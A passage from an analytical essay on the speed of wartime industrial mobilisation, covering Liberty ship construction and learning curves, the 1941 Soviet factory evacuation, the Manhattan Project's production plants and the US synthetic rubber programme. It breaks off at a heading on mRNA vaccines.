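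Henry Kaiser, the contractor who ran Richmond and several other western yards, had already tried this in September. One of his yards launched a ship after ten days with its boilers installed, steam up and 87 percent of the work complete, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Delivery on Sunday* (1942). It was due for delivery on the fourteenth day. The Bureau's shortest time for any Liberty ship is 21 days, so its figures must leave out the *Peary* and probably the September ship too.

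Thompson describes the *Peary* as a publicity stunt under exceptional circumstances. The next fastest ship at Richmond took 25 days. The yard could not routinely build ships as fast as the *Peary* because each launch used up a full set of sections, and the shops needed weeks to make another. If Richmond had launched a ship from each of its 12 berths every 4 days and 15 hours, with a day between ships to lay the next keel, it would have launched about 775 ships a year, more than the 720 Liberty ships that all American yards delivered in 1944. The fabrication shops, steel mills and engine works were far too small to support that rate.

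### How much did the shipbuilders learn?

Economists have long used Liberty ships as their cleanest example of learning by doing, because many yards built the same ship repeatedly. In 1945 Allan Searle found that each doubling of a yard's cumulative output cut the hours per ship by 12 to 24 percent. In 1965 Leonard Rapping estimated that each doubling went with an 11 to 34 percent increase in output, holding labour and equipment constant. But he had no data on equipment, so he used the number of berths, which hardly changed.

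Thompson found better data in the National Archives, including auditors' records of the hours Calship spent on each ship and files on its investment approvals, monthly employment by shift and the later history of each hull. The Commission's first two approvals, in January and April 1941, paid for 14 berths and their supporting shops. They came to $9.1 million, a third of what it eventually authorised. In January 1942, after Calship had laid 19 keels, the Commission approved more fabrication buildings and automatic welding equipment. Bigger cranes followed in June. The number of berths stayed nearly the same, but workers had far more equipment around each one.

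Thompson fitted Rapping's equation to Calship and found that each doubling of past output was associated with about 23 percent more monthly output (2^0.30 ≈ 1.23). When he replaced past output with the capital authorised so far, each doubling was associated with about 27 percent more (2^0.34 ≈ 1.27). Past output and authorised capital had grown almost in step, with a correlation of 0.91 between their logarithms, so neither equation could separate the effect of experience from that of capital.

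In his 1997 paper, Thompson went on to divide up the fall in hours per ship at Calship:

- The unfinished yard accounts for a 45 percent reduction over the first 20 ships, which workers had to build before all the cranes and shops were ready.
- Later investment accounts for a further 70 percent reduction.
- Hiring more workers pushed hours back up by 30 percent.
- About 5 percent of the reduction remains unexplained on average, which he says leaves no room for learning by doing.

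The last conclusion is too strong. Thompson assumed that nobody learned anything while building the first 20 ships, when people usually learn fastest. His measure of capital was also imprecise, and he used the date and cumulative output to correct it statistically. If experience saved labour directly, that correction would make the saving look like an effect of capital. This may explain his implausibly large estimate that 1 percent more capital cut hours by 1.6 percent.

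The journal version, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 2001), makes a milder claim. Its abstract reports that the estimated rate of learning is sensitive to the new capital data and that yards achieved part of the gain by letting quality fall. Equipment clearly accounted for much of the gain that economists had credited to experience, though the Calship records can't show exactly how much. The distinction affects how fast anyone could repeat the feat, because a planner can install large cranes before work starts on the first ship, but a new workforce has to gain experience by building ships.

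Researchers also disagreed about how quickly yards lost what they had learned. Turnover was high, and departing workers might have taken their skills with them. According to kingcnut's *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, Linda Argote and colleagues estimated in 1990 that shipyards lost 15 to 25 percent of their knowledge a month, and later corrections lowered this to 3 to 6 percent. At 20 percent a month, a yard that stopped building would keep 7 percent of its knowledge after a year, compared with 69 percent at 3 percent a month. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used the archival data to control for changes in the type of ship, and concluded that the rate was much lower than earlier studies had found and might well be zero.

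Yards also kept much of their efficiency when they switched to a similar ship. The Victory ship succeeded the Liberty and could sail faster. The first 16 of its simplest version took an average of 668,000 labor hours each, compared with 1,310,000 for the yards' first ten Liberty ships. Much of a yard's knowledge may not have depended on particular people, since its cranes, layout and procedures remained even when many welders left.

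### Why some hulls cracked

On 16 January 1943 the new welded tanker *Schenectady* broke almost in two while moored in calm water at Portland, Oregon, with a noise that people heard a mile away. Ten emergency ships had already suffered serious fractures, but the *Schenectady* broke in full view of a city. By June 1946, 103 Liberty ships had cracked badly enough to sink or be in danger of sinking, and another 291 had less serious fractures, together about 15 percent of all Liberty ships. Few sank because of the cracks. By June 1944 a congressional subcommittee had counted five losses from structural failure.

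Hulls usually cracked only when several causes combined. Ship steel bends before it breaks when warm but becomes brittle below a certain temperature, and much wartime plate was brittle at winter sea temperatures. Cracks could then start at the square corners of the deck hatches, where stress concentrates, or at the small notches left by bad welds, which have the same effect.

Welding also let the cracks spread from plate to plate. A crack in a riveted hull tends to stop at the edge of a plate, but a welded hull is in effect a single piece of steel, so a crack can run all the way around it. When the ore carrier *Belle Isle* split across its deck in February 1943, the rivets in its side seams kept it from breaking apart completely.

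The Maritime Commission set up a board to investigate the hull cracks and ordered design changes between February and April 1943, and more in early 1944. Yards rounded and reinforced the hatch corners and riveted straps onto the hull to stop cracks from spreading. Steel that stayed tough in the cold mostly came later.

Thompson tested whether haste had made fractures more likely by comparing the labour hours spent on each Calship hull with its later fractures. Among ships begun before May 1943, the chance of a fracture over two and a half years of service rose from almost nothing to about a third as direct labour per ship fell from 1.25 million hours to 350,000. For ships built as quickly after the design changes, the chance was about one in ten. The link remained when he controlled for the date of keel laying, so it does not just reflect a gradual change in the steel or the design.

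Inspectors found plausible reasons for weak welds. Some yards paid bonuses for fast work, and a few welders laid unmelted metal rods in a joint and covered them with a thin weld. Automatic welding, which yards expanded in late 1942, also produced weak joints. The American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated safety inspections, had told yards early in 1942 that finishing serviceable ships soon mattered more than making them fully durable.

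Even so, poor quality explains little of the gain in speed. Thompson assumed that a dangerous fracture took a ship out of service for two months and required 150,000 hours of repairs. On that basis, the expected loss from fractures never exceeded 3 percent of the labour used to build Calship's first ship, though his estimate does not include crew deaths.

### What limited the best yards

At the four largest yards, hours per ship fell only 3 percent between ships 191–200 and ships 291–300, compared with about 12 percent on an 80 percent learning curve. The average building time rose from 32 days to 36. The Bureau thinks this was probably because the yards were switching to other types of ship, so 32 days was not necessarily the shortest time they could have sustained. They also had less reason to hurry, since the submarine threat had receded.

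For much of the war, yards could have built more ships if they had received more material. In October 1942 Vice Admiral Howard Vickery, who oversaw construction for the Maritime Commission, promised 24 million tons of shipping by the end of 1943 and said that yards could substantially exceed this if they had the materials. The yards delivered 27.4 million tons over 1942 and 1943.

Each Liberty ship needed 3,425 tons of hull steel, including 2,725 tons of plate, according to the SS John W. Brown's *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*. At the 1943 rate of three ships a day, mills had to supply more than 8,000 tons of plate a day for Liberty ships alone. Faster assembly does not reduce the plate each ship needs, so if the mills could supply only enough for three ships a day, building ships faster would have left berths empty. Thompson suspects that steel shortages slowed Calship in 1942, but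 the surviving inventory records are too incomplete to test this.

The same was true of engines. Each one weighed 140 tons, and the yards needed three a day from outside makers such as the Hendy Iron Works. More berths would not have helped without more of both. Yards could shorten outfitting by installing boilers, pipes and machinery before launch, but crews still had to connect and test the systems and take the ship to sea. The *Peary*'s crews did this in three days, and nothing about welding or fitting-out seems to have physically required anything close to the three weeks that the fastest routine ship took.

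## How did the Soviet Union move its factories east and restart them?

Unlike the new American shipyards, many Soviet arms factories were within the enemy's reach. They stood in the west and south of the country, in the path of the German army that invaded on 22 June 1941. Over the next six months, crews took the machinery out of hundreds of them, loaded it onto trains and set it up again far to the east, mostly in the Urals, the Volga region and western Siberia. Some factories were assembling tanks again within weeks.

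### An improvised evacuation

According to Harrison's *Barbarossa* (1992), nobody had a usable plan for the evacuation because Soviet doctrine held that the army would stop any invader at the frontier, and suggesting otherwise had come to count as treason. Two days after the invasion, Stalin set up the Evacuation Council, which assigned factories their new locations. Individual leaders such as Nikolai Shvernik and Alexei Kosygin improvised much of the rest.

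The order in which crews stripped a plant depended on how much time they had. Ermolov (2010), in *Evacuation of Factories of Armor Industry in 1941*, used newly opened archives to reconstruct how the tank plants moved. The diesel-engine shop of Leningrad's Kirov works left in July, before the front came close. Crews kept each section's equipment together on one train, and 16 trains carried 1,022 pieces of equipment and 3,260 employees to Sverdlovsk in the Urals. At the Mariupol steelworks, which made armour, one rolling mill filled 800 wagons, and managers gave priority to equipment that would be hard to replace.

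Harrison (2008), in *Industry and the Economy*, puts the size of the whole evacuation at a million wagonloads. By early 1942 the railways were shipping 36,000 to 37,000 wagonloads a day, a third of the prewar figure. A million wagonloads equalled about nine days of traffic at the prewar rate, or four weeks at the reduced rate. The railways could manage that total, but the trains were often in the wrong place. Troop trains had priority, so evacuated machinery could wait on sidings for days. Wagons that went too far east did not return in time for the next load.

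The usual count of evacuated enterprises is 1,523. Edwards, in *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*, describes these as large enterprises involved in defence production. Thousands of other organisations also moved. Harrison estimates that the evacuation involved up to an eighth of the assets of Soviet industry. The count of 1,523 covers enterprises that left and doesn't show how many restarted. Many split up or merged on the way. For example, the government divided the equipment of Kharkov's tractor factory among five plants. Regional totals are still changing. *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, reports that archives in the region list 329 whole or partial enterprises that restarted there, many more than historians had assumed.

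### From Kharkov to Nizhny Tagil

The locomotive works at Kharkov in Ukraine, also called Factory No. 183, made the T-34 medium tank. The Soviet Union moved the factory to a railway-wagon works at Nizhny Tagil in the Urals.

| Date | Event | Days from the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 1941 | Stalin's war cabinet orders an evacuation in two stages | 0 |
| 19 September | First train leaves | 7 |
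| 4 October | War cabinet orders everything out by 15 October | 22 |
| Mid-October | Last of 43 trains leaves | about 33 |
| 25 October | German troops enter Kharkov | 43 |
| 8 December | First 25 tanks at Nizhny Tagil | 87 |
| March 1942 | Monthly output passes Kharkov's | 170–200 |

Most of these dates come from Ermolov. The train dates come from *List of the stations* on Memorial Pobeda 79, a commemorative website. According to the list, the first tank was produced on 18 December and the 25th tank by the end of that month.

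The original plan was to move tank production in two stages without stopping it. Half the machines and workers would leave while the other half kept building at least seven tanks a day, and the second half would follow once the first was producing in the Urals. Three weeks later, the front was so close that the war cabinet abandoned the two-stage plan.

The Kharkov locomotive works needed about six months from the evacuation order, or five from the last train, to regain its former rate in Nizhny Tagil. Its tanks of 8 December came a little over seven weeks after the last trains, but workers had made the parts in Kharkov, so that time covers only the restart of assembly. Making the parts in Nizhny Tagil was much harder, and the director lost his job over it in February. Harrison reports that the Kharkov "tractor factory" was delivering tanks again after seven weeks, but he probably means the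 locomotive works, since the timing matches and the tractor factory no longer existed as a unit.

Later records show that crews left more equipment behind than was first reported. According to reports written just after the trains left, only a few items too awkward to move remained. Planners had expected 2,100 wagons from No. 183 alone, but only about 1,500 wagons of evacuated equipment reached Nizhny Tagil from all sources. Another 320 of the factory's wagons were still missing at the end of December, and Ermolov treats them as lost.

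Even fewer people arrived. Of the 17,988 workers the factory had employed in 1940, 2,859 (16 percent) made the journey, as did 41 percent of the engineers and technicians. The government had planned houses for 40,000 people by 1 January, but by the end of February builders had finished housing for only 20,000, much of it in dugouts. Many of the dugouts flooded in the spring, and some workers fled.

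### Why restarts were quick

Six months is still far less than the two years a new factory typically takes from announcement to finished building, mainly because much of the receiving plant already existed. The wagon works was nearly complete when the war began, with large empty halls and its own foundry and forge. It also provided 208,000 square metres of housing, more than twice what builders added that winter. Ermolov found that by March 1942 the main evacuated tank plants were all producing more than they had before the move. He credits the capacity of the receiving plants and reorganised production methods.

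The tractor works at Chelyabinsk, also in the Urals, had an even better start because it had been preparing to make the heavy KV tank before the war. On 1 July 1941 the war cabinet told it to build 555 by the end of the year, according to *Nado razduvat delo vovsyu* ("We must expand this for all we are worth"), a Russian history of the tank industry's first months at war. Ten weeks later the government decided to move Leningrad's Kirov tank works there. By then German troops had cut the last railway out of Leningrad, so equipment and people had to leave across Lake Ladoga or by air. Chelyabinsk made 514 tanks in 1941, or 93 percent of the July target. Much of the apparently rapid restart was therefore production that planners had expected before the merger, although Chelyabinsk might have fallen further short without the people from Leningrad.

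Managers also skipped normal construction steps. At Chelyabinsk, crews installed machines in unfinished workshops, sometimes without pouring concrete bases. Harrison cites a Soviet manager's memoir about a large press that the plant needed to stamp turret parts. Setting up such a press took four to six months in peacetime, but the crew ate and slept beside it and had it running within two weeks.

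Working around the clock would cut four to six months to between five and eight weeks, not to a fortnight, because a week has 168 hours, 3.5 times as many as a 48-hour working week. The rest of the difference must have come from a larger or better organised crew, skipped checks, or exaggeration in the memoir. The fortnight also excludes work on the foundations, which were already in place.

Another advantage for a factory was already knowing its product. The Krasnoye Sormovo works in Gorky did not have to move, but it built ships, and on 1 July the war cabinet ordered it to start making T-34s. It made about 161 by the end of the year, compared with 710 planned, and did not reach the monthly rate planned for January 1942 until July, a year after the order. Its engineers had to redo most of the drawings to suit their own equipment, and it received only 219 of the 405 machine tools it had been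 promised. Because it lacked one large lathe, drivers took turret rings to Moscow and back by road.

After moving from Kharkov to Nizhny Tagil, No. 183 recovered its old rate in about half the time that Krasnoye Sormovo took to reach its target. No. 183 had brought tools, half-finished parts and 1,456 engineers and technicians, many of whom probably knew the tank well. The comparison is not entirely fair to Krasnoye Sormovo, which made 83 tanks in December 1941, when Nizhny Tagil had assembled only 25.

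Designers made the T-34 easier to build. They eliminated 5,641 parts and cut the standard time for machining a hull from 260 hours to 80, according to Military Review's *T-34*. Because so few experienced workers remained, the simpler design probably mattered as much as the evacuated machines.

### Wartime claims and actual output

*Soviet Industry* (1941), a correspondent's account of the evacuation printed in New Zealand's Evening Post on 31 October, reported that a Leningrad factory dismantled in August was back in full production three weeks later. It also reported that a thousand factories had moved just as successfully.

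The three-week restart is possible because that factory left early and merged with a small plant that was already working. The claim about a thousand factories does not fit the output figures. The table gives monthly averages from Harrison (1994), in *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II*.

| Quarter | Aircraft | Heavy and medium tanks | Light tanks | Cartridges, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
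| 1941, second | 993 | 365 | 90 | 346 |
| 1941, third | 2,200 | 477 | 184 | 510 |
| 1941, fourth | 1,059 | 384 | 348 | 284 |
| 1942, first | 1,247 | 715 | 845 | 243 |
| 1942, second | 2,001 | 1,084 | 1,029 | 333 |
| 1942, third | 2,463 | 1,549 | 818 | 395 |
| 1942, fourth | 2,768 | 1,688 | 512 | 400 |

Aircraft output halved in the last quarter of 1941 and took until the third quarter of 1942 to recover. Cartridge output stayed below its earlier peak throughout 1942. Heavy and medium tank output recovered within a quarter, so looking only at tank plants makes the recovery seem faster than it was. Light tank output kept rising through the winter, partly because the new T-60 used an adapted car engine and could be built in factories that could not make the T-34.

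Official targets were far above what the plants could produce. An order of 27 December 1941, translated in Tank Archives' *Order of the People's Commissariat of Defense #80-Mss* (2019), required four plants to make 1,423 KV heavy tanks and T-34 medium tanks in January 1942, including 430 at No. 183. Over the first quarter, Soviet industry's monthly output of heavy and medium tanks averaged half the four-plant target.

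Moving the factories caused only part of the fall in output. By the end of 1941 total industrial output was half its prewar level, and the production of ball bearings, cable and rolled nonferrous metal had almost stopped, so even a plant that had never moved could run out of parts. Labour shortages lasted longer, and some factories evacuated in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers.

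The machines that arrived could go back to work quickly. Three plants from the Moscow area merged in Sverdlovsk, where 1,842 machine tools had arrived by 1 January 1942. Of these, 1,286 were already running and 400 had gone to other factories, so fewer than a tenth were idle. The new plant had completed its first tank on 15 December, eight weeks after the order to evacuate.

### Why the Soviet Union outproduced Germany

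Germany began with the stronger industry. The two countries made similar amounts of steel and each had nearly 20 million people in industry, construction and transport, but German workers were more productive. Harrison compares estimates of Soviet output per industrial worker that range from 40 percent or less to 80 percent of the German level. Germany then overran much of the Soviet Union's industry. Yet in 1942 Soviet factories made 24,700 tanks and self-propelled guns to Germany's 6,200, and 21,700 combat aircraft to Germany's 11,600. Soviet arms output was close to its wartime peak by the end of that year, 18 months before Germany's.

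Harrison rules out several possible causes of the gap between the Soviet Union and Germany. Soviet industry was not larger or more efficient than Germany's, and the country's huge rural population could not easily leave the farms because food was already short. Both governments had invested heavily in arms before the war and had unrealistic mobilisation plans. Forced labour does not explain the gap either, since it supplied only 68,000 of the 853,000 workers who joined the Soviet defence industry in 1942, while Germany came to rely on millions of foreign labourers and prisoners.

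The remaining difference between Germany and the Soviet Union was how they organised production. At the start of 1944 Germany was making 42 types of aircraft and 18 types of tank and armoured vehicle, compared with 18 and 6 in the Soviet Union. Eight Soviet factories built 77 percent of the country's wartime aircraft, and one of them made more than 15,000 Il-2 ground-attack planes. Long production runs like this gave workers time to learn, as they did on the Liberty ships. Harrison thinks the German armed forces insisted on specialised weapons and constant improvements, and that German industry kept a craft tradition which Soviet leaders had largely suppressed in the 1930s.

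Productivity figures fit this account. Value added per hour in Soviet engineering and metalworking was 82 percent higher in 1942 than in 1940. In Germany, output per munitions worker fell by a quarter between 1939 and 1941, and most of the later gain came in 1943 and 1944.

Mass production is a plausible cause, but Harrison may not have ruled out all the others. His list does not include how far each government was willing to run down its civilian economy, and in 1942 the Soviet Union was investing nothing beyond what it needed for the war. Germany also built 244 submarines that year, using steel and labour that could have gone into tanks. The counts of weapon types date from 1944, so they are only indirect evidence about 1942, when the Soviet lead was largest.

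### The cost to civilians

Between the first and second halves of 1941, coal and electricity supplies fell by a third, and iron and steel supplies by as much as half. German conquests caused much of the decline, and the arms drive made it worse. The defence industry's share of rolled steel rose from 13 percent in 1940 to 49 percent in 1942. In *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945*, Harrison (1989) found that munitions output quadrupled between 1940 and 1944, while output per hour in civilian industry probably fell before recovering.

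People ate less and worked longer. Total consumption halved between 1940 and 1942, though fewer people were left on Soviet territory, and in 1943 consumption per head was about 40 percent below its prewar level. The average industrial week rose from 48 hours to 54 or 55. Military tribunals tried about 200,000 defence workers a year for leaving their jobs. According to Edwards, between 17 and 25 million civilians moved east, and many fell ill and died from malnutrition and exposure. Harrison estimates that at least 2,000 civilians died prematurely on an average day in 1942. These deaths were disproportionately in labour camps and besieged Leningrad, so most did not result from moving factories.

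Harrison judged that at the end of 1942 the Soviet Union could have sustained its war effort for only a few more months. The victory at Stalingrad and growing Allied aid then stabilised the economy.

### Moving factories and creating them

The tank plants show that a country can move a working industry and restore its output in about six months if the destination already has buildings, power and steel. The Soviet Union had spent more than a decade putting these in place. Its fixed capital in metallurgy and machine building grew more than eightfold between 1928 and 1940. It could not have quickly replaced the machines it evacuated, because its output of machine tools fell by two fifths during 1941. The relocated factories made up some of their losses with equipment from their host plants and unlabelled freight they found on the railways.

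Progress was much slower where the host plant was not ready. Factory No. 174 received its order to leave Leningrad in September 1941 and went to Chkalov, now Orenburg. It had not finished unloading there when the government sent it on to Omsk the following March. The plant in Omsk needed major extensions. The factory made its first tanks there in June 1942, and in December, nine months after the order to move to Omsk, it made 110 of the 250 tanks the government had planned.

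## What happened when a new process had almost unlimited money and talent?

The workers who restarted the Soviet tank plants already knew how to build a tank. Engineers in three other emergency programmes had to mass-produce something they had never made in quantity. The programmes were the American atomic bomb project of 1942 to 1945, the American synthetic rubber programme of the same years, and the effort to produce mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. Money hardly limited any of them once governments had committed, and both wartime programmes had high priority for rationed materials. Each programme spent time learning how its process behaved, building plants, and running them until they had made enough to be useful.

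### Building before the science was settled

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of a material that can sustain a fast chain reaction, either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. Plutonium forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and nobody had yet built a working reactor when President Roosevelt authorised the project in January 1942.

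The Manhattan Project built its production reactors at Hanford in Washington State and two main uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Y-12 plant used giant magnets to bend beams of uranium so that the lighter atoms landed in a separate collector. K-25 pumped uranium gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often.

In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, the project's new director, asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. They said probably within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests (Lenfle 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). He went ahead anyway, and by November the project's leaders had decided to go straight from research to full-scale production. The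 chemical company DuPont designed Hanford, its components and a smaller trial plant at Oak Ridge at the same time.

| | Hanford B Reactor | Y-12 | K-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction begins | June to October 1943 (accounts differ) | February 1943 | June to late summer 1943 (accounts differ) |
| First operation | 26 September 1944 | November 1943 | January 1945 |
| Main setback | Xenon in the reactor | Shorted magnet coils | No working barrier |
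| Enough material for one bomb | About 30 May 1945 | 17 July 1945 | Fed Y-12 |

The B Reactor's construction time depends on the start date used. *Hanford B Reactor*, from the American Society of Civil Engineers, counts from 7 June 1943, nearly 16 months before the first chain reaction. The Atomic Heritage Foundation dates groundbreaking for the cooling-water plant to 27 August 1943 and the start of work on the reactor core to February 1944, less than eight months before the chain reaction. The Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark* (2020) gives 11 months, from October 1943 to the loading of fuel.

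### Three technical setbacks

Columbia University and two companies ran large programmes to develop the barrier for K-25, but the plant was a third complete before they succeeded, according to Voices of the Manhattan Project's *K-25*. The National Park Service's *K-25 History Center* explains that planners had already reduced the plant's role in 1943, when they decided that K-25 would enrich uranium only to about 50 percent and Y-12 would finish the job. By breaking ground before the barrier was ready, Groves saved the time crews would have needed to build that first third afterwards, but starting early could not speed up the barrier's development.

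Y-12 had a more ordinary problem. Soon after the first magnets started up in November 1943, their coils short-circuited, largely because of dirt and moisture in the cooling oil. Groves sent coils back to their manufacturer for cleaning, according to EECAP's *Allis-Chalmers Company Information*. A second set of magnets was running by late January 1944, so the fault delayed the work by about two months. Engineers already knew how to keep oil clean and space windings properly, so more careful design would probably have prevented it.

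Hanford's setback involved physics that nobody had measured. The B Reactor lost power and shut down within hours of starting up, then later regained power without any repair. Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont plotted the readings and recognised the pattern of radioactive decay. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*, the physicist John Wheeler then proposed that the reactor was making radioactive iodine, which decayed into xenon, and that the xenon was absorbing the neutrons needed for the chain reaction. Enrico Fermi confirmed this by calculation. The reactor could start again as the xenon decayed.

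Diagnosing the problem took days. The solution was to add uranium, which was possible without rebuilding the core because DuPont had built spare fuel tubes, 2,004 in all. One Hanford veteran recalled that Fermi had thought 1,500 would be enough. In late December, about three months after the first start, operators restarted the reactor with all the tubes in use.

Xenon poisoning is a property of the process, but it need not have come as a surprise. The trial reactor at Oak Ridge ran at too little power to reveal it, and a longer test at higher power elsewhere might have done so. DuPont's engineers did not predict the problem, but they avoided a worse delay by leaving a margin for whatever the physicists had missed. The Chemical Engineer's *History of Nuclear Engineering Part 2* notes that the physicists had originally expected to do all the development and design and leave only construction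 to engineers.

### Accumulating enough for a bomb

After the plants started, it took time to produce enough material for a weapon. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. In *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, Wellerstein (2025) used declassified records to reconstruct the shipments to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The last column below shows how long 64 kilograms would have taken to accumulate at each rate.

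| Date | Total shipped, kg | Recent rate, grams a day | Days per bomb at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 1944 | 3.3 | 53 | 1,212 |
| 4 March 1945 | 26.4 | 200 | 320 |
| 17 July 1945 | 64.3 | 340 | 188 |
| 9 September 1945 | 104.4 | 842 | 76 |
| 30 December 1945 | 256.8 | 1,853 | 35 |

Y-12 took nine months from groundbreaking to first operation, and another 20 to ship enough uranium for one bomb. At the rate it reached in December 1945, producing that much would have taken five weeks. Most of the 20 months therefore went to getting the plants to work well and bringing more of them into use.

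Some of this time was avoidable. The project had treated its ways of separating uranium as rivals and rejected a simpler method, thermal diffusion, because it looked poor on its own. In June 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested using it to enrich the uranium slightly before the other plants took over. Magnets fed with uranium containing 1.4 percent uranium-235 instead of 0.7 percent collect roughly twice as much uranium-235, so even slight enrichment helps. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of an experimental Navy plant, and production began in early 1945. By April it was clear that the best sequence was thermal diffusion, then K-25, then Y-12.

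The thermal diffusion plant cost about $16 million of the project's $2 billion, according to figures on Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data. Combining the methods required no discovery, although planners could not choose the best sequence until they knew how K-25 performed. If they had considered the plants as a single system in 1942, they might have built the thermal diffusion plant a year or more earlier.

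Plutonium accumulated slowly for a different reason. Wellerstein estimates from a barely legible graph that Hanford had processed about 70 tons of irradiated uranium by August 1945 and obtained 33 kilograms of plutonium, less than half a kilogram per ton. The fuel had to spend weeks in the reactor and then more weeks under water, until enough of its radioactivity had decayed for chemists to process it. Nobody can speed up this decay, although managers can choose how much remaining radiation to accept. Los Alamos had received 6.4 kilograms by 30 May, slightly more than one bomb core, and 12.5 kilograms by 27 June.

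### What the parallel routes bought

In May 1942 James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, argued for pursuing several ways of separating uranium in parallel. Five methods looked equally promising, but unforeseen problems might delay any of them by six months or a year. If the project dropped some immediately, he wrote, it could be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

The benefit of each extra route shrinks quickly. If each route independently has an even chance of succeeding in time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 50 percent with one route, 75 with two, 88 with three and 94 with four. Lenfle notes that economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, later concluded that attempts beyond three or four added little.

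In the spring of 1944 the Manhattan Project came close to having neither uranium nor plutonium it could use in a bomb. None of its plants was enriching uranium well enough. In April, Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor and found that its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples. The laboratory had planned to use a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another, but with this plutonium the chain reaction would begin too early and the bomb would fizzle. Oppenheimer had kept a small group working on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. In July he reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks, and the project successfully tested an implosion bomb on 16 July 1945.

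The project had to run a reactor to learn that its bomb design was wrong. Theory alone would not have revealed this sooner, and the earlier plutonium, which came from a cyclotron, contained too little of the troublesome isotope, plutonium-240, to show how the production material would behave.

The uranium for the first bomb was complete within a day of the plutonium test. A planner with perfect foresight could therefore have built only the plutonium plant at Hanford, saved most of the $1.2 billion spent at Oak Ridge, and had a bomb in about the same month. Pursuing several routes at once protected against choosing the wrong one and later supplied more bombs. It did not produce the first bomb much sooner than the best single route would have, and it would have delayed that bomb if the other routes took people and materials the best one needed.

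With better foresight, the project's leaders might also have chosen a different process. They set gas centrifuges aside in 1942, but Karl Cohen, a physicist on the project, argued after the war that centrifuges could have produced a bomb in 1944. Centrifuges later became the standard way to enrich uranium. But wartime engineers never built a centrifuge plant, so Cohen's date doesn't account for the setbacks they would have had with one.

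### Synthetic rubber

The rubber programme had far less to discover. In early 1942 Japan overran the plantations that supplied 97 percent of America's natural rubber. Chemists already knew how to make a substitute, and Germany was manufacturing it. The American version, GR-S, combined about three parts butadiene with one part styrene. Companies already made styrene commercially, but they had little experience making butadiene because it had no other commercial use.

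The dates below come mainly from Field's *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (2025), with quantities in long tons of 2,240 pounds.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1939 | Standard Oil of New Jersey begins talks with the military |
| November 1940 | Advisers propose plants for 100,000 tons a year |
| February 1941 | Jesse Jones, the government's chief lender, cancels the programme |
| May 1941 | Jones accepts a 40,000-ton programme |
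| December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor; no butadiene plant is under construction |
| January to September 1942 | The yearly target rises from 400,000 to 845,000 tons |
| February to April 1943 | The first large butadiene plants start |
| February 1944 | The largest petroleum-based butadiene plant starts |
| 1945 | GR-S output reaches about 756,000 tons |

Jones thought the supply was unlikely to be interrupted and did not want to waste public money. In September 1940 officials had told Roosevelt that the plants would take 18 months to build. If construction had begun that November, butadiene might have been available by about May 1942, nine to eleven months earlier than it was, and no chemical or engineering problem caused this delay.

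Once the government had committed, construction was quick. At Institute, West Virginia, crews began building the units that turned butadiene and styrene into rubber in August 1942 and had them operating seven months later. According to the West Virginia Encyclopedia, nearly 7,000 men worked there at the peak, in 12-hour shifts around the clock, seven days a week. The first rubber left the plant on 31 March 1943.

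The choice of raw material made the programme slower than it had to be. Standard Oil had designed it around petroleum, which promised cheaper rubber in the long run and a market for refinery by-products. But the company's preferred process was untested, and its plants needed more valves, pumps and heat exchangers, which other war industries also wanted. Butadiene could also be made from alcohol, and the country had surplus grain and idle distilling capacity. In May 1942, after pressure from farm states, the government raised planned production of rubber from alcohol from 40,000 to 220,000 tons a year.

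The three large alcohol plants opened in 1943. By the end of June 1944, they had produced 321,000 of the 425,000 tons of butadiene made, while the four petroleum plants on Field's list had produced 65,000. Over the months each had been open, the alcohol plants had averaged about 130 percent of rated output and the petroleum plants about 60 percent. This comparison overstates the difference because two of the petroleum plants had opened only in 1944 and were still increasing production. One small petroleum plant, running since May 1943, had also exceeded its rated output. But the late openings were part of the problem, since the more complicated plants took longer to build.

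Total GR-S output rose about 200-fold in three years, from 3,721 tons in 1942 to 756,042 in 1945, according to the Polymer Science Learning Center, an educational website. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) gives 3,271 tons for the period to mid-1942, which may be the same figure with two digits swapped. Denain and Rivière, who also use this programme as a precedent, put its growth at 4.65 times a year. Like their figure for tanks, this rate depends heavily on a very small starting output.

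Making more synthetic rubber did not immediately produce enough tyres. Manufacturers had to blend it with natural rubber for almost every product, and aircraft and heavy truck tyres could contain no synthetic rubber. The blends took longer to mill and needed up to a third more labour. From January to August 1944, milling capacity limited how much rubber of any kind the country could use. A government committee had predicted the shortage of milling capacity in 1942.

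Growing natural rubber was even slower. In March 1942 Congress provided $45 million, largely to grow guayule, a desert shrub that contains latex. Guayule takes four years to mature, and farmers ploughed most of it under before it yielded much. In 1930 Major Dwight Eisenhower had recommended subsidising the crop, early enough for it to mature before the war.

Field argues that the best solution was to stockpile natural rubber before the war. He estimates that buying and storing as much as the synthetic plants later produced would have cost about $780 million, compared with roughly $2.2 billion to build and run the plants. His estimate assumes a price of 20 cents a pound for an extra 1.34 million tons, more than the United States imported in 1941. Southeast Asian growers had spare capacity, but purchases on that scale would probably have raised the price. Even at double the price, stockpiling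 would have been cheaper, and it needed no new process.

### The mRNA vaccines

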